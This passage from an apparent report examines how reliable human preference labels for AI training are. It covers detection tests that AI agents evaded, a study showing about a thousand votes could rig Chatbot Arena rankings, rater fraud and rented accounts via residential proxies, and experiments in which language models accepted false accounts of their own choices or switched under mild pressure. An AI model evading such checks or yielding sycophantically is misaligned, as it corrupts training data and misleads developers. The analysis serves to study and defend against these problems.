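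Repeated testing helps a vendor more. If a test has only a 5% chance of catching an agent in any one session, it has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once over 59 sessions. But if the test also wrongly flags an honest rater in 1% of sessions, about 45% of honest raters will be flagged at least once over the same number of sessions. The vendor should therefore count flags instead of acting on the first one. Over 59 sessions, it would expect about three flags for an agent and fewer than one for an honest rater.

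This calculation may be too optimistic because it treats each session as a fresh chance to catch the agent, and a program that passes a test once will often pass it again. Repetition also makes the tests easier to learn. A survey participant might see a hidden instruction or an odd question once, whereas a rater who spends months on a project sees the same types of check repeatedly and can compare notes with colleagues. Knowledge of the tests allowed one agent to escape detection entirely, so a vendor that never changes its checks is in a worse position than a survey researcher who runs a study once.

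Typing measurements are the best single test, but they don't help when a rater only clicks. Hidden instructions might still work if an agent reads the whole page. Like missing image descriptions, though, they can cause problems for blind raters, whose screen readers may read the hidden text aloud.

### Votes and ratings from the public

Some recruitment channels don't vet anyone, and an open survey link, unlike a panel, often doesn't limit how many false answers one person can submit. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a team that launched a survey in September 2025 and shared the link openly through professional and social media networks. The team expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them. Even if all 60 expected people had answered,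 they would have made up under 3% of the data.

Public comparisons of chatbots have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, visitors type a question, read two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Its operators use the votes to rank models with the Bradley–Terry method, which also underlies reward models. They have released some of the votes as datasets that developers can use for training. Voters are unpaid, so they lack the usual motive for fraud, but a company or its admirers could gain from a better ranking.

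In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues used an offline simulation of the site to test how hard it would be to manipulate such a ranking. About a thousand votes were enough to change it. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could identify which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time. The experiment shows that manipulation is feasible, not that anyone has done it. Rothschild and colleagues draw the same distinction about surveys.

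The researchers worked on defences with the site's developers. The site already had software to block bots, a way of detecting malicious users, and limits on how quickly a visitor could vote. It was also adding a CAPTCHA and a login. The results above suggest that a CAPTCHA will stop simple scripts but only some of the better agents. Limits on voting don't depend on telling people from machines. If each account can cast ten votes, a thousand votes require a hundred accounts. The protection is then only as good as the site's control over new accounts, which is one reason for the interest in personhood credentials.

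An operator can also look for improbable voting records. If a model normally wins 30% of its comparisons, an honest visitor has about a six in a million chance of voting for it ten times in a row. The chance of voting for it twice in a row is 9%, so this check works on accounts that vote often but is little help with those that vote rarely.

Ratings collected inside a product are less controlled than those from a vetted panel but more controlled than those from an open link. A company such as OpenAI knows which account clicked the thumbs-up button, how old the account is and what else it does. The company also decides when to show a user two answers to compare, so an attacker can't simply request a thousand comparisons. The thumbs buttons are easier to abuse because a user can click them on any reply. Little is public about how many of these clicks come from software or how companies filter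 them.

Cai and Li's method of pairing a stronger model with a weaker one wouldn't help much in detecting automated respondents, because a language model posing as a user would probably favour the stronger model at least as reliably as an attentive person would.

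## Investigations of fraud in the data-labelling industry

Experiments on attention checks show what software could do to a labelling project. Journalists and researchers have also investigated what people in the industry did, by reading internal documents, interviewing workers and answering advertisements from people who sell accounts. This evidence can establish that something happened and how it worked. It is much weaker on how often it happened, because reporters hear from people who are willing to talk and see documents that someone chose to leak.

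### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, a data vendor, recruits many of its raters through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for more than $14 billion. The business magazine Inc. then reported on Scale's earlier work for Google, based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes Inc.'s findings.

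The documents concern Bulba Experts, a programme that produced training data for Google's AI systems. Its contributors were supposed to be experts in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, however, many of them submitted what Scale's staff called spam, which the staff described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The last item presumably means reasoning that ChatGPT wrote and contributors submitted as their own.

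Former workers told Inc. how this could happen. Some projects required advanced degrees, but a former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed contributors' work, said that nobody checked for them and that Scale ran no background checks. The manager said the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue, where they spammed every task. There weren't enough reviewers to track them down, so many were paid. Some of those Scale did catch came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

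To combat fraud, Scale's staff advised supervisors to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing, and wrote memos urging the company to reject or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Business Insider also found exposed Scale files naming workers whom the company suspected of cheating, though those suspicions may have been wrong.

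Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Such safeguards would be consistent with most of what Inc. reported, since Scale could have paid contributors for gibberish and then removed it before delivery. Inc. only raised the question of whether Google's data was ever muddied, in a passage quoted in *AI Management* (2025), a commentator's blog post.

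The weakness in Scale's answer is that a vendor can only remove the spam it recognises, and fluent text from ChatGPT is much harder to recognise than gibberish. In the 2023 summarising study on Mechanical Turk, the ready-made detector GPTZero caught six of ten ChatGPT texts. If ZeroGPT did equally well and 20 of every 100 submissions were machine-written, deleting the ones it caught would remove 12 and leave 8, so about 9% of the delivered batch would still be machine-written. ZeroGPT's detection rate and the share of machine-written submissions are assumptions here, because nobody outside Scale and Google has the real figures.

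Google's decision to stop working with Scale doesn't settle the matter either, because it came after Meta took its stake, and a company has good reason not to buy training data from a firm that its rival half owns. Meta's experience is slightly more informative. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* relays a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's data subpar and shifted work to Mercor and Surge. But Casilli, a sociologist, is a fierce critic of the industry who likens the deal to a Ponzi scheme, and poor data can have many causes besides fraud.

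He also cites the journalists of Africa Uncensored, who reported after a year-long investigation that companies had recruited thousands of highly qualified people as "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. If that is right, a vendor can sell ordinary labels as expert ones even if every rater is honest.

A developer's own instructions can also make feedback less reliable. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to stop skipping prompts that needed specialised knowledge. Instead, they were to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. Google responded that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how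 well its systems work. If so, bad ratings in that programme would give Google a wrong picture of its model's performance without directly changing the model.

### The market in verified accounts

When a vendor bars people from a whole country, the honest and skilled ones there lose their work too, and some of them look for another way in. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems and their effects on people, sent two reporters into the market that serves them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade that works roughly like this:

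1. **Sign-up.** A resident of a high-wage country gives Outlier a name, address and phone number, confirms the phone number, and supplies an identity document and tax details. Outlier then marks the account as ready for work.
2. **Sale or rental.** The resident, or a broker who has collected the resident's details, offers the account on Facebook or WhatsApp. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members.
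3. **Use from abroad.** The new user connects through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through an ordinary home connection in the account's country. Platforms can recognise the addresses of commercial VPNs, but a residential address looks like any other customer's.
4. **Payment.** Outlier pays the registered owner, usually through PayPal, and the owner passes on a share.

The motive is that Outlier pays people according to where they live. A seller offered the reporters an account that he claimed earned $35 an hour. If its owner gave 40% to the person doing the work, that person would make $14 an hour and the owner would keep $21.

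To test the chain, one of the reporters used the name Bartolome and offered Spanish details to "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account. Felix began the sign-up through a Spanish proxy, the confirmation message reached the Spanish phone, and Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. The reporters stopped there. Felix did not need to forge anything, because the document would have been genuine and belonged to the person named on the account. Checking it would have shown whether a real person held the account, but not who would do the tasks.

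Bartolome then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30 for what he called a fraud extension, and then $50 more. The reporters gave up after paying $100 and never received an account. Some advertisements are therefore scams, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of working accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups dealt in both real and fake accounts, and that about 40 of these groups have since been removed.

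In their last test the reporters posed as "Tudor", an account owner from Romania offering 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people replied from Kenya, where Remotasks had operated on a large scale until it closed its business there in March 2024. "Victor" called the offer "not bad" but said a Canadian owner was giving him 50%. "Jonathan" sent images with dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he had used. "Mugo" said he ran a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters did not watch any of them work, and people looking for work have a reason to exaggerate. But they described the same method, and Jonathan's images contain details that would have been tedious to invent.

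According to Victor, some renters last because they submit good work, as he does, while accounts get suspended for poor work. A vendor that looks mainly at quality will therefore remove careless renters and keep diligent ones. If the developer wants to know how Italians judge a reply in Italian, a diligent renter does more harm than an obvious spammer, because nobody will notice and discard the renter's labels.

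A coordinator with 40 accounts, like Mugo, could also tell a whole team what to answer, though he didn't say that he had done so. In the earlier calculation, a group that agreed on arbitrary answers earned more than careful raters once it made up about 26% of the pool. Forty accounts would reach that share in a project with about 150 raters but would be negligible in one with 10,000.

This trade in accounts can harm most of the people involved. The worker gets less than half the pay and has no contract to enforce. The account's owner hands identity documents to strangers, and another member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud. The client no longer knows who is reading its confidential material. AlgorithmWatch's sources say that sharing accounts isn't always criminal. Families in many countries take turns on one account, and some food couriers lend theirs to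 undocumented friends for free.

The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks. Its spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that the company also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it deactivates accounts where necessary. Some independent evidence supports this. Mugo was complaining about such a crackdown, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier said it had begun banning many more people and investigating the Facebook rings. The number of rented accounts that remain is unknown, possibly even to Outlier.

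### Apparent bots who were people abroad

Sellers also offer survey accounts, and this trade explains some data that researchers had blamed on software. Leib Litman, a professor at Lander College and co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated such data with colleagues between 2018 and 2023. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they recruited Mechanical Turk workers with a history of good or poor data and showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Among the workers with a poor history, 96% used the Indian names.

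These workers also made mistakes typical of humans. They answered yes more often than no, as someone hoping to qualify for more studies might, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. When a response looked like a bot's, the team invited the respondent to a video interview and found that the respondent was human. Litman and his colleagues also came across online groups that share advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

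The picture test works because workers who hide their location with a proxy still use the English of the place where they learned it. It would probably work less well now, since a chatbot can name the picture in American English. The 96% applies only to workers the team already knew to be bad, so it isn't the share of all Mechanical Turk workers who were in India. Litman's company sells protection against such respondents, but the interviews are strong evidence that the respondents interviewed were human.

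If 5% of a survey's respondents answer yes to every question, 5% of people will appear to do something that nobody does. In 2020 a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman and other researchers tried to replicate it and found serious problems with the data. Litman recommends trap questions, such as one about a meal at a restaurant that doesn't exist, though these wouldn't stop a program like Westwood's.

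Litman and Westwood agree that people are still the most common source of bad survey data. Westwood worries that the threats from people and AI will merge, because those who sell accounts overseas could include capable AI tools with them. A buyer would then get both a real person's account history and software that can do the work.

### Contractors who used AI on OpenAI projects

Some raters working under their own names also use AI to do the work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox found that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for this. He obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, whom he didn't name because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Two of them said that vendors had removed people for using AI. One had used AI themselves and showed him what they presented as a termination letter,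 which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

A contractor told Cox that among thousands of people "there are tons that have been caught", which is an impression, not a count. According to one of the documents, the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, so a hundred dismissals would seem like a lot in a staff chat but would be less than 1% of the workforce. Dismissals also don't show how many people used AI and kept their jobs.

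The reviewers who look for AI use on these projects follow very different rules from those at Scale. They may not use GPTZero or any other detector, because the guidelines call such tools unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, including repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. Contractors also post examples in a chat channel and ask each other whether the work is AI-generated. "Usually the answer is yes", one of them said, but nobody in the channel knows the true answer, so their agreement is weak evidence.

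Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Its reply didn't cover what happens to the labels those workers had already submitted, which is what a developer would most want to know.

A fourth contractor, who has rated replies for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing at random without paying attention, and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst reply to sabotage the training. Checks on identity or AI use would not catch this, because a real person made each choice unaided, even though the choices didn't reflect that person's judgment. If 80% of people prefer reply A and a tenth of the raters report the opposite of their real view, A's share falls to 74%. Saboteurs acting separately can't reverse a majority unless they make up more than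 half of the pool. The contractor doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating prompts, and on these figures that seems right.

### Pay, time limits and the case for using a chatbot

The contractor with the termination letter told Cox, "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me". AlgorithmWatch studied the conditions in which people make that choice, contacting more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewing over 50 of them at length. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes one of them, John, who joined Outlier from Brighton in December 2024 at $15 an hour. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he actually earned about $11 an hour. Counting all unpaid work, other workers estimated that they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United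 States and $7 in Germany.

Much of the work is done against an on-screen timer. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that jobs meant to take an hour often take longer. If the time runs out, they can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they earn nothing if they don't finish in the extra time. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours on a document that the system had flagged for two faults, but could find and fix only one and stood to earn nothing for the task.

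Some incentives openly reward speed. Workers told Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the Paris research group DiPLab, about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. That is about one task every seven minutes without sleep, or one every three and a half minutes over a twelve-hour day, a pace at which few people could keep reading two long replies carefully.

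Work can also disappear suddenly. Several of AlgorithmWatch's interviewees waited weeks for tasks, and one compared competing for them to a lottery. According to Business Insider, Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that a large project for Meta was ending, and soon offered them a similar one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before.

Dismissal is a weak threat to raters who expect the work to stop soon anyway. Suppose a chatbot saves a rater an hour on each task, the rater values that hour at $10, and the vendor catches 1% of such tasks and closes the account. The rater then gains on average by using the chatbot if they expect to earn less than $1,000 more from the account, since 1% of that is less than $10. Someone with 30 hours of work a week at $15 an hour earns $1,000 in under three weeks, so they have good reason to be careful. Someone who gets a single $15 task a week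 would need more than a year to earn that much.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation, though. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments in the same line of work. Higher pay gives raters more to lose if their accounts are closed, but it also makes each hour saved by cheating worth more. Such pay would cover the cost of running the agent that beat every test in the survey experiment. Many raters would refuse to cheat whatever the financial incentive. In the 2023 trial on Prolific, most people didn't use a model, even though the work was dull and nobody had forbidden it.

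Raters may reasonably doubt that the client wants careful work. Google's contractors who rated its Bard chatbot in 2023 had instructions that read "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug. In a statement reported by Fortune (2023), Google said that it tests its products rigorously and doesn't rely only on raters to improve them.

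Workers have taken some of these complaints to court. In December 2024 a former contractor, Steve McKinney, sued Scale in San Francisco for unpaid wages and for treating employees as independent contractors. He said it had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. Another suit, over overtime and rest periods, followed in January 2025. Mercor faced three class actions within seven months, also over its use of independent contractors, according to Futurism's *AI Exploitation*. The claims in these suits are allegations about pay and employment status. They are relevant to the quality of feedback because a contractor paid by the task earns less per hour when they spend longer reading.

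### Wrongful accusations

The guidelines that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to explain to raters why they suspect AI, since people who know the signs will hide them. This is sensible for catching cheats, and survey researchers give similar advice about keeping tests secret, but it gives an honest rater no reasons to rebut. Someone who writes quickly, repeats phrases and likes dashes shows the signs reviewers look for, though Xu and Malkin's study found that speed is a poor sign of chatbot use. If reviewers were wrong about 1% of 10,000 honest contractors, a hundred people would lose their work without knowing why.

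False accusations also weaken the deterrent. In the calculation above, a rater has a 1% chance of losing the account for each task done with a chatbot. If the vendor also wrongly closes accounts after 0.5% of honest tasks, working honestly only halves that risk, and using the chatbot is now profitable for anyone who expects to earn less than $2,000. If the two rates were equal, working honestly would not reduce the risk.

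A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of model replies for Outlier for about three days and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed to say that the worker had breached its policy, suspended the account, and paid nothing. The worker asked for an explanation and got no proper response. The accusation may have been correct, since AlgorithmWatch had only the worker's side and Outlier didn't answer its specific questions about pay. But a vendor that keeps the wages of people it suspends has a financial reason not to look hard for its own mistakes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes similar grievances among data workers in the United States, with sections on unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work.

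Vendors may hold records that could settle such disputes. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group alleges that Outlier tracks workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds and makes them repeat identity and face checks without explanation. DiPLab found that the tracking data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none received an answer.

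Scale called the claims unfounded. The company says that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, that workers consent to its practices, and that they know their pay rates before accepting a task (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). A spokesperson added that some projects record screen activity with a separate tool that workers switch on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

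If Scale keeps recordings that detailed, it could use them to check an accusation before closing an account, and an accused rater could use them to appeal. A replay would show whether the rater pasted an answer or typed it slowly with corrections, but not whether they were copying it from a phone.

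## Experiments on whether a label reflects the rater's own judgment

A label can fail to reflect the rater's own judgment even when the account holder does the work personally, without a chatbot, and tries to do it well. The rater may have no view about the two replies, or may have picked up a view from something on the screen. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on the same crowdsourcing platforms that supply raters.

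### Swapping a rater's choice

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then in some trials showed them the face they had turned down as if they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The effect is called choice blindness.

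Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on preference labels. Fifty people from Prolific each judged 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference data:

1. The participant read a short conversation and two replies side by side, and picked the better reply.
2. On half of the trials, a new page showed one reply, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it, and asked for a written reason.
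3. On four of the 20 trials, the reply on that page was the one the participant had rejected.

The page showed only one reply and didn't say whether the participant had picked A or B. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the reply they had rejected, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

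Wu sorted the 200 written reasons by what they described:

| Written reason | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Describes the reply the participant really chose | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped reply | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

The 91% who didn't object doesn't measure how many labels lacked judgment, because each participant had clicked freely before the swap. When participants didn't object and gave a reason specific enough to trace to one of the replies, it described their real choice 62% of the time, so many apparently remembered something of what they had picked. Crowdworkers may also hesitate to object because they depend on requesters' approval, or may assume they misclicked when they see the wrong reply. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Many of the pairs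 may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

The experiment is stronger evidence that asking raters to confirm their labels afterwards can miss alterations. A rater would probably confirm a label that someone had altered, at least if the vendor showed only one reply. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both replies on the screen, which would presumably help.

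Wu also tested whether language models notice when their choices are misreported. Fifteen models judged 200 pairs and explained each choice, and Wu then thanked them for preferring the other reply and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the models could reread their own answers in the conversation, whereas the human participants had no record of theirs. When Wu reduced the models' first answers to the choice alone, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

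Mild pressure made models switch their choice far more often than misinformation did. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but told it that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of trials. There was no equivalent test for people, so it isn't known whether raters would switch as readily.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured how much damage swapped labels do. The experiment trained two small reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. The usual way to monitor a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the human-preferred reply higher. For the smaller model, the results were:

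| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A drop of 0.9 points would probably not prompt anyone to investigate. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

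The Bradley–Terry model predicts the halved gap. If 80% of people prefer reply A, swapping 22% of the labels at random lowers A's recorded share to two-thirds, which halves the score gap from 1.39 to 0.69. Accuracy doesn't change, because A still scores higher and accuracy depends only on which reply does. The smaller gap matters later, when the main model is trained to raise its scores, because the scores then count for less against the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

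Random swaps do less damage than swaps of close pairs. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs that the reward model scored most similarly, the signal nearly vanished, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on clean labels. Swapping the 30% with the largest score gaps did far less harm. Raters are most likely to have no firm view, or to accept someone else's, when a pair is close.

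To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then had each reward model pick the reply it scored highest. An uncorrupted reward model rated the picks. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more replies. The scores would rise anyway, since the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. A developer who monitors only these scores could mistake the rise for progress. The test did not include full reinforcement learning, and both reward models are much smaller than commercial ones, which may tolerate more label errors.

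Better statistical tests exist. Comparing a corrupted model with a clean one detected 20% corruption every time and 10% corruption about two times in three. But the clean model has to be trained on clean labels, and a developer that had those would need the test less. Errors of this size have gone unnoticed in practice. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which reply won in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by reading the data months after its release.

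### Raters who see an AI's suggestion

Some labelling tools show the rater a model's answer and ask them to check it. This is authorised, unlike secretly consulting a chatbot, but it can affect the labels in a similar way. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as a line of text, as the same text with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's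 suggestions the workers also chose:

| Workers who had to choose the theme | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted answers produced the most unanimity. Workers who saw suggestions mostly reported more confidence in their answers than the unaided group, but they weren't faster. They also failed the comprehension questions about as often as the unaided workers, so a requester relying on those questions to check attention would have seen nothing wrong.

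Anchoring may not explain all of this shift. With 20 themes to consider, an unaided worker could easily overlook one, and a suggestion might remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text by its speaker's characteristics, reports cases where a language model identified something the human annotators had missed. In the New York data, unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while workers with suggestions found it in 19. The experiment shows that the count depends heavily on what the tool displayed, but it can't show which count is better because there is no agreed right answer.

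The problem is worse when a developer uses such labels to evaluate a model, because they can inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same in both cases. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model, also rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

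People also correct suggestions less often when correcting takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that the workers believed an AI had read from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in some. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

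Everyone in that experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't measure how much suggestions change people's answers. It does show a problem with forms that require extra work to disagree. A preference tool that pre-selects a reply and asks for a written reason only when the rater changes it would probably collect too many agreements.

Neither experiment showed raters an AI's verdict on which of two replies was better, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. Themes in a conversation are closer to preferences than emissions figures are, because reasonable people can disagree about themes. If the effect carries over, every identity check would miss it, because the right person would still read the replies and choose the label without pasting anything. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal it either, because agreement goes up when they all see the same suggestion. An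 accurate record of who submitted the label and when would reveal the influence only if it also listed what was on the screen.

### Collecting the judgment before it can change

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's analysis until the rater has answered. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* made their first judgments before seeing any model output. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used the same order to collect 3,516 annotations from 599 people on Prolific. Each rater read a scenario in which an AI agent had to send a message or take some other action for a user. They marked whether each of two versions of the message or action leaked private information or left out something relevant, then picked the better version and explained why. The page then showed an AI-written comparison, which listed the information in each version without judging either, and raters could revise their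 answers.

Raters agreed on the preferred version 78% of the time, which is fairly high for a matter of judgment. This agreement doesn't show that answering first reduced anchoring, because all the labels came from the same design. Tamber and colleagues had also kept only pairs where at least two of three language models agreed that one version was better, which probably removed many close calls.

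Older experiments on decision-making provide better evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in those experiments, making people decide before they see AI advice can reduce their reliance on it. But a rater who knows that they can revise may enter anything as a first answer and wait for the analysis. The developer should therefore store both answers, which would also show how often the analysis changed people's minds. Hiding the tool's analysis also doesn't stop raters from consulting a chatbot on their phones.

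#### Written reasons

Tamber and colleagues required a written reason for every item and used a language model to flag vague ones. They then manually reviewed raters with many flagged reasons and removed the poor raters and all their work. This can catch raters who repeatedly write "good response". But in Wu's experiment, a fifth of the reasons defended a reply that the participant had rejected, and when participants didn't notice a swap, their reasons were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. A specific reason is therefore good evidence that the rater read the reply in front of them, but weaker evidence of why they chose it. Asking for the reason while both replies are visible, as PrivacyAlign did, should make it more informative.

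Raters' reasons can also be used as training data. Tamber and colleagues found that language models judged privacy more reliably when given people's labels and explanations for other replies to the same prompt.

#### Asking twice

A rater with a stable view should give the same answer to the same question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

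The researchers examined 44 cases where the same person scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by 15 points or more. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, a survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion but answer anyway. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

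Wording also affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes testing whether raters' working conditions also shift their labels. Such a shift would fit with the time pressure workers describe.

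Repeating questions shows a developer which answers are unstable, but it is less clear what to do with the raters who gave them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests. Consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. But filtering for consistency could raise the scores even if all raters had the same standards, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who answers at random averages about 50. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

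They also concede that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. The repeated-comparison checks that Liu and colleagues analysed would show how stable such choices are, but a rater who uses the same chatbot each time would pass them.

#### Letting raters decline

A rater who sees no difference between two replies has to invent a preference if the form offers only A and B. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. There isn't yet comparable evidence for preference labels.

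Suppose 60 of 100 raters have no preference, and 70% of them pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough. The other 40 do have a preference, and favour the shorter reply by 24 to 16. The longer reply then wins by 58 to 42, although most raters with a preference chose the shorter one. With a "no preference" button, the developer would see the 24–16 split and know that most raters had no preference. The button would also attract raters who want to finish quickly, so it should take as much effort as the others, for instance by requiring a reason for any answer.

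### Instructions that tell raters what to prefer

Two raters can have firm, stable views and still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the item won't reveal this, because each rater gives the same answer every time. Developers address it by defining the terms in their instructions, sometimes at great length.

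A label can record the developer's preference instead of the rater's. Suppose the instructions require a neutral answer to questions about elections, and a rater thinks the franker of two replies is better but marks the neutral one. The rater has done the job correctly, and the developer may want exactly this, since a company has to decide for itself how its product will handle elections. An expert can check whether such a label is correct, so it matters less who produced it. A language model given the same instructions might do equally well, which is the idea behind Constitutional AI.

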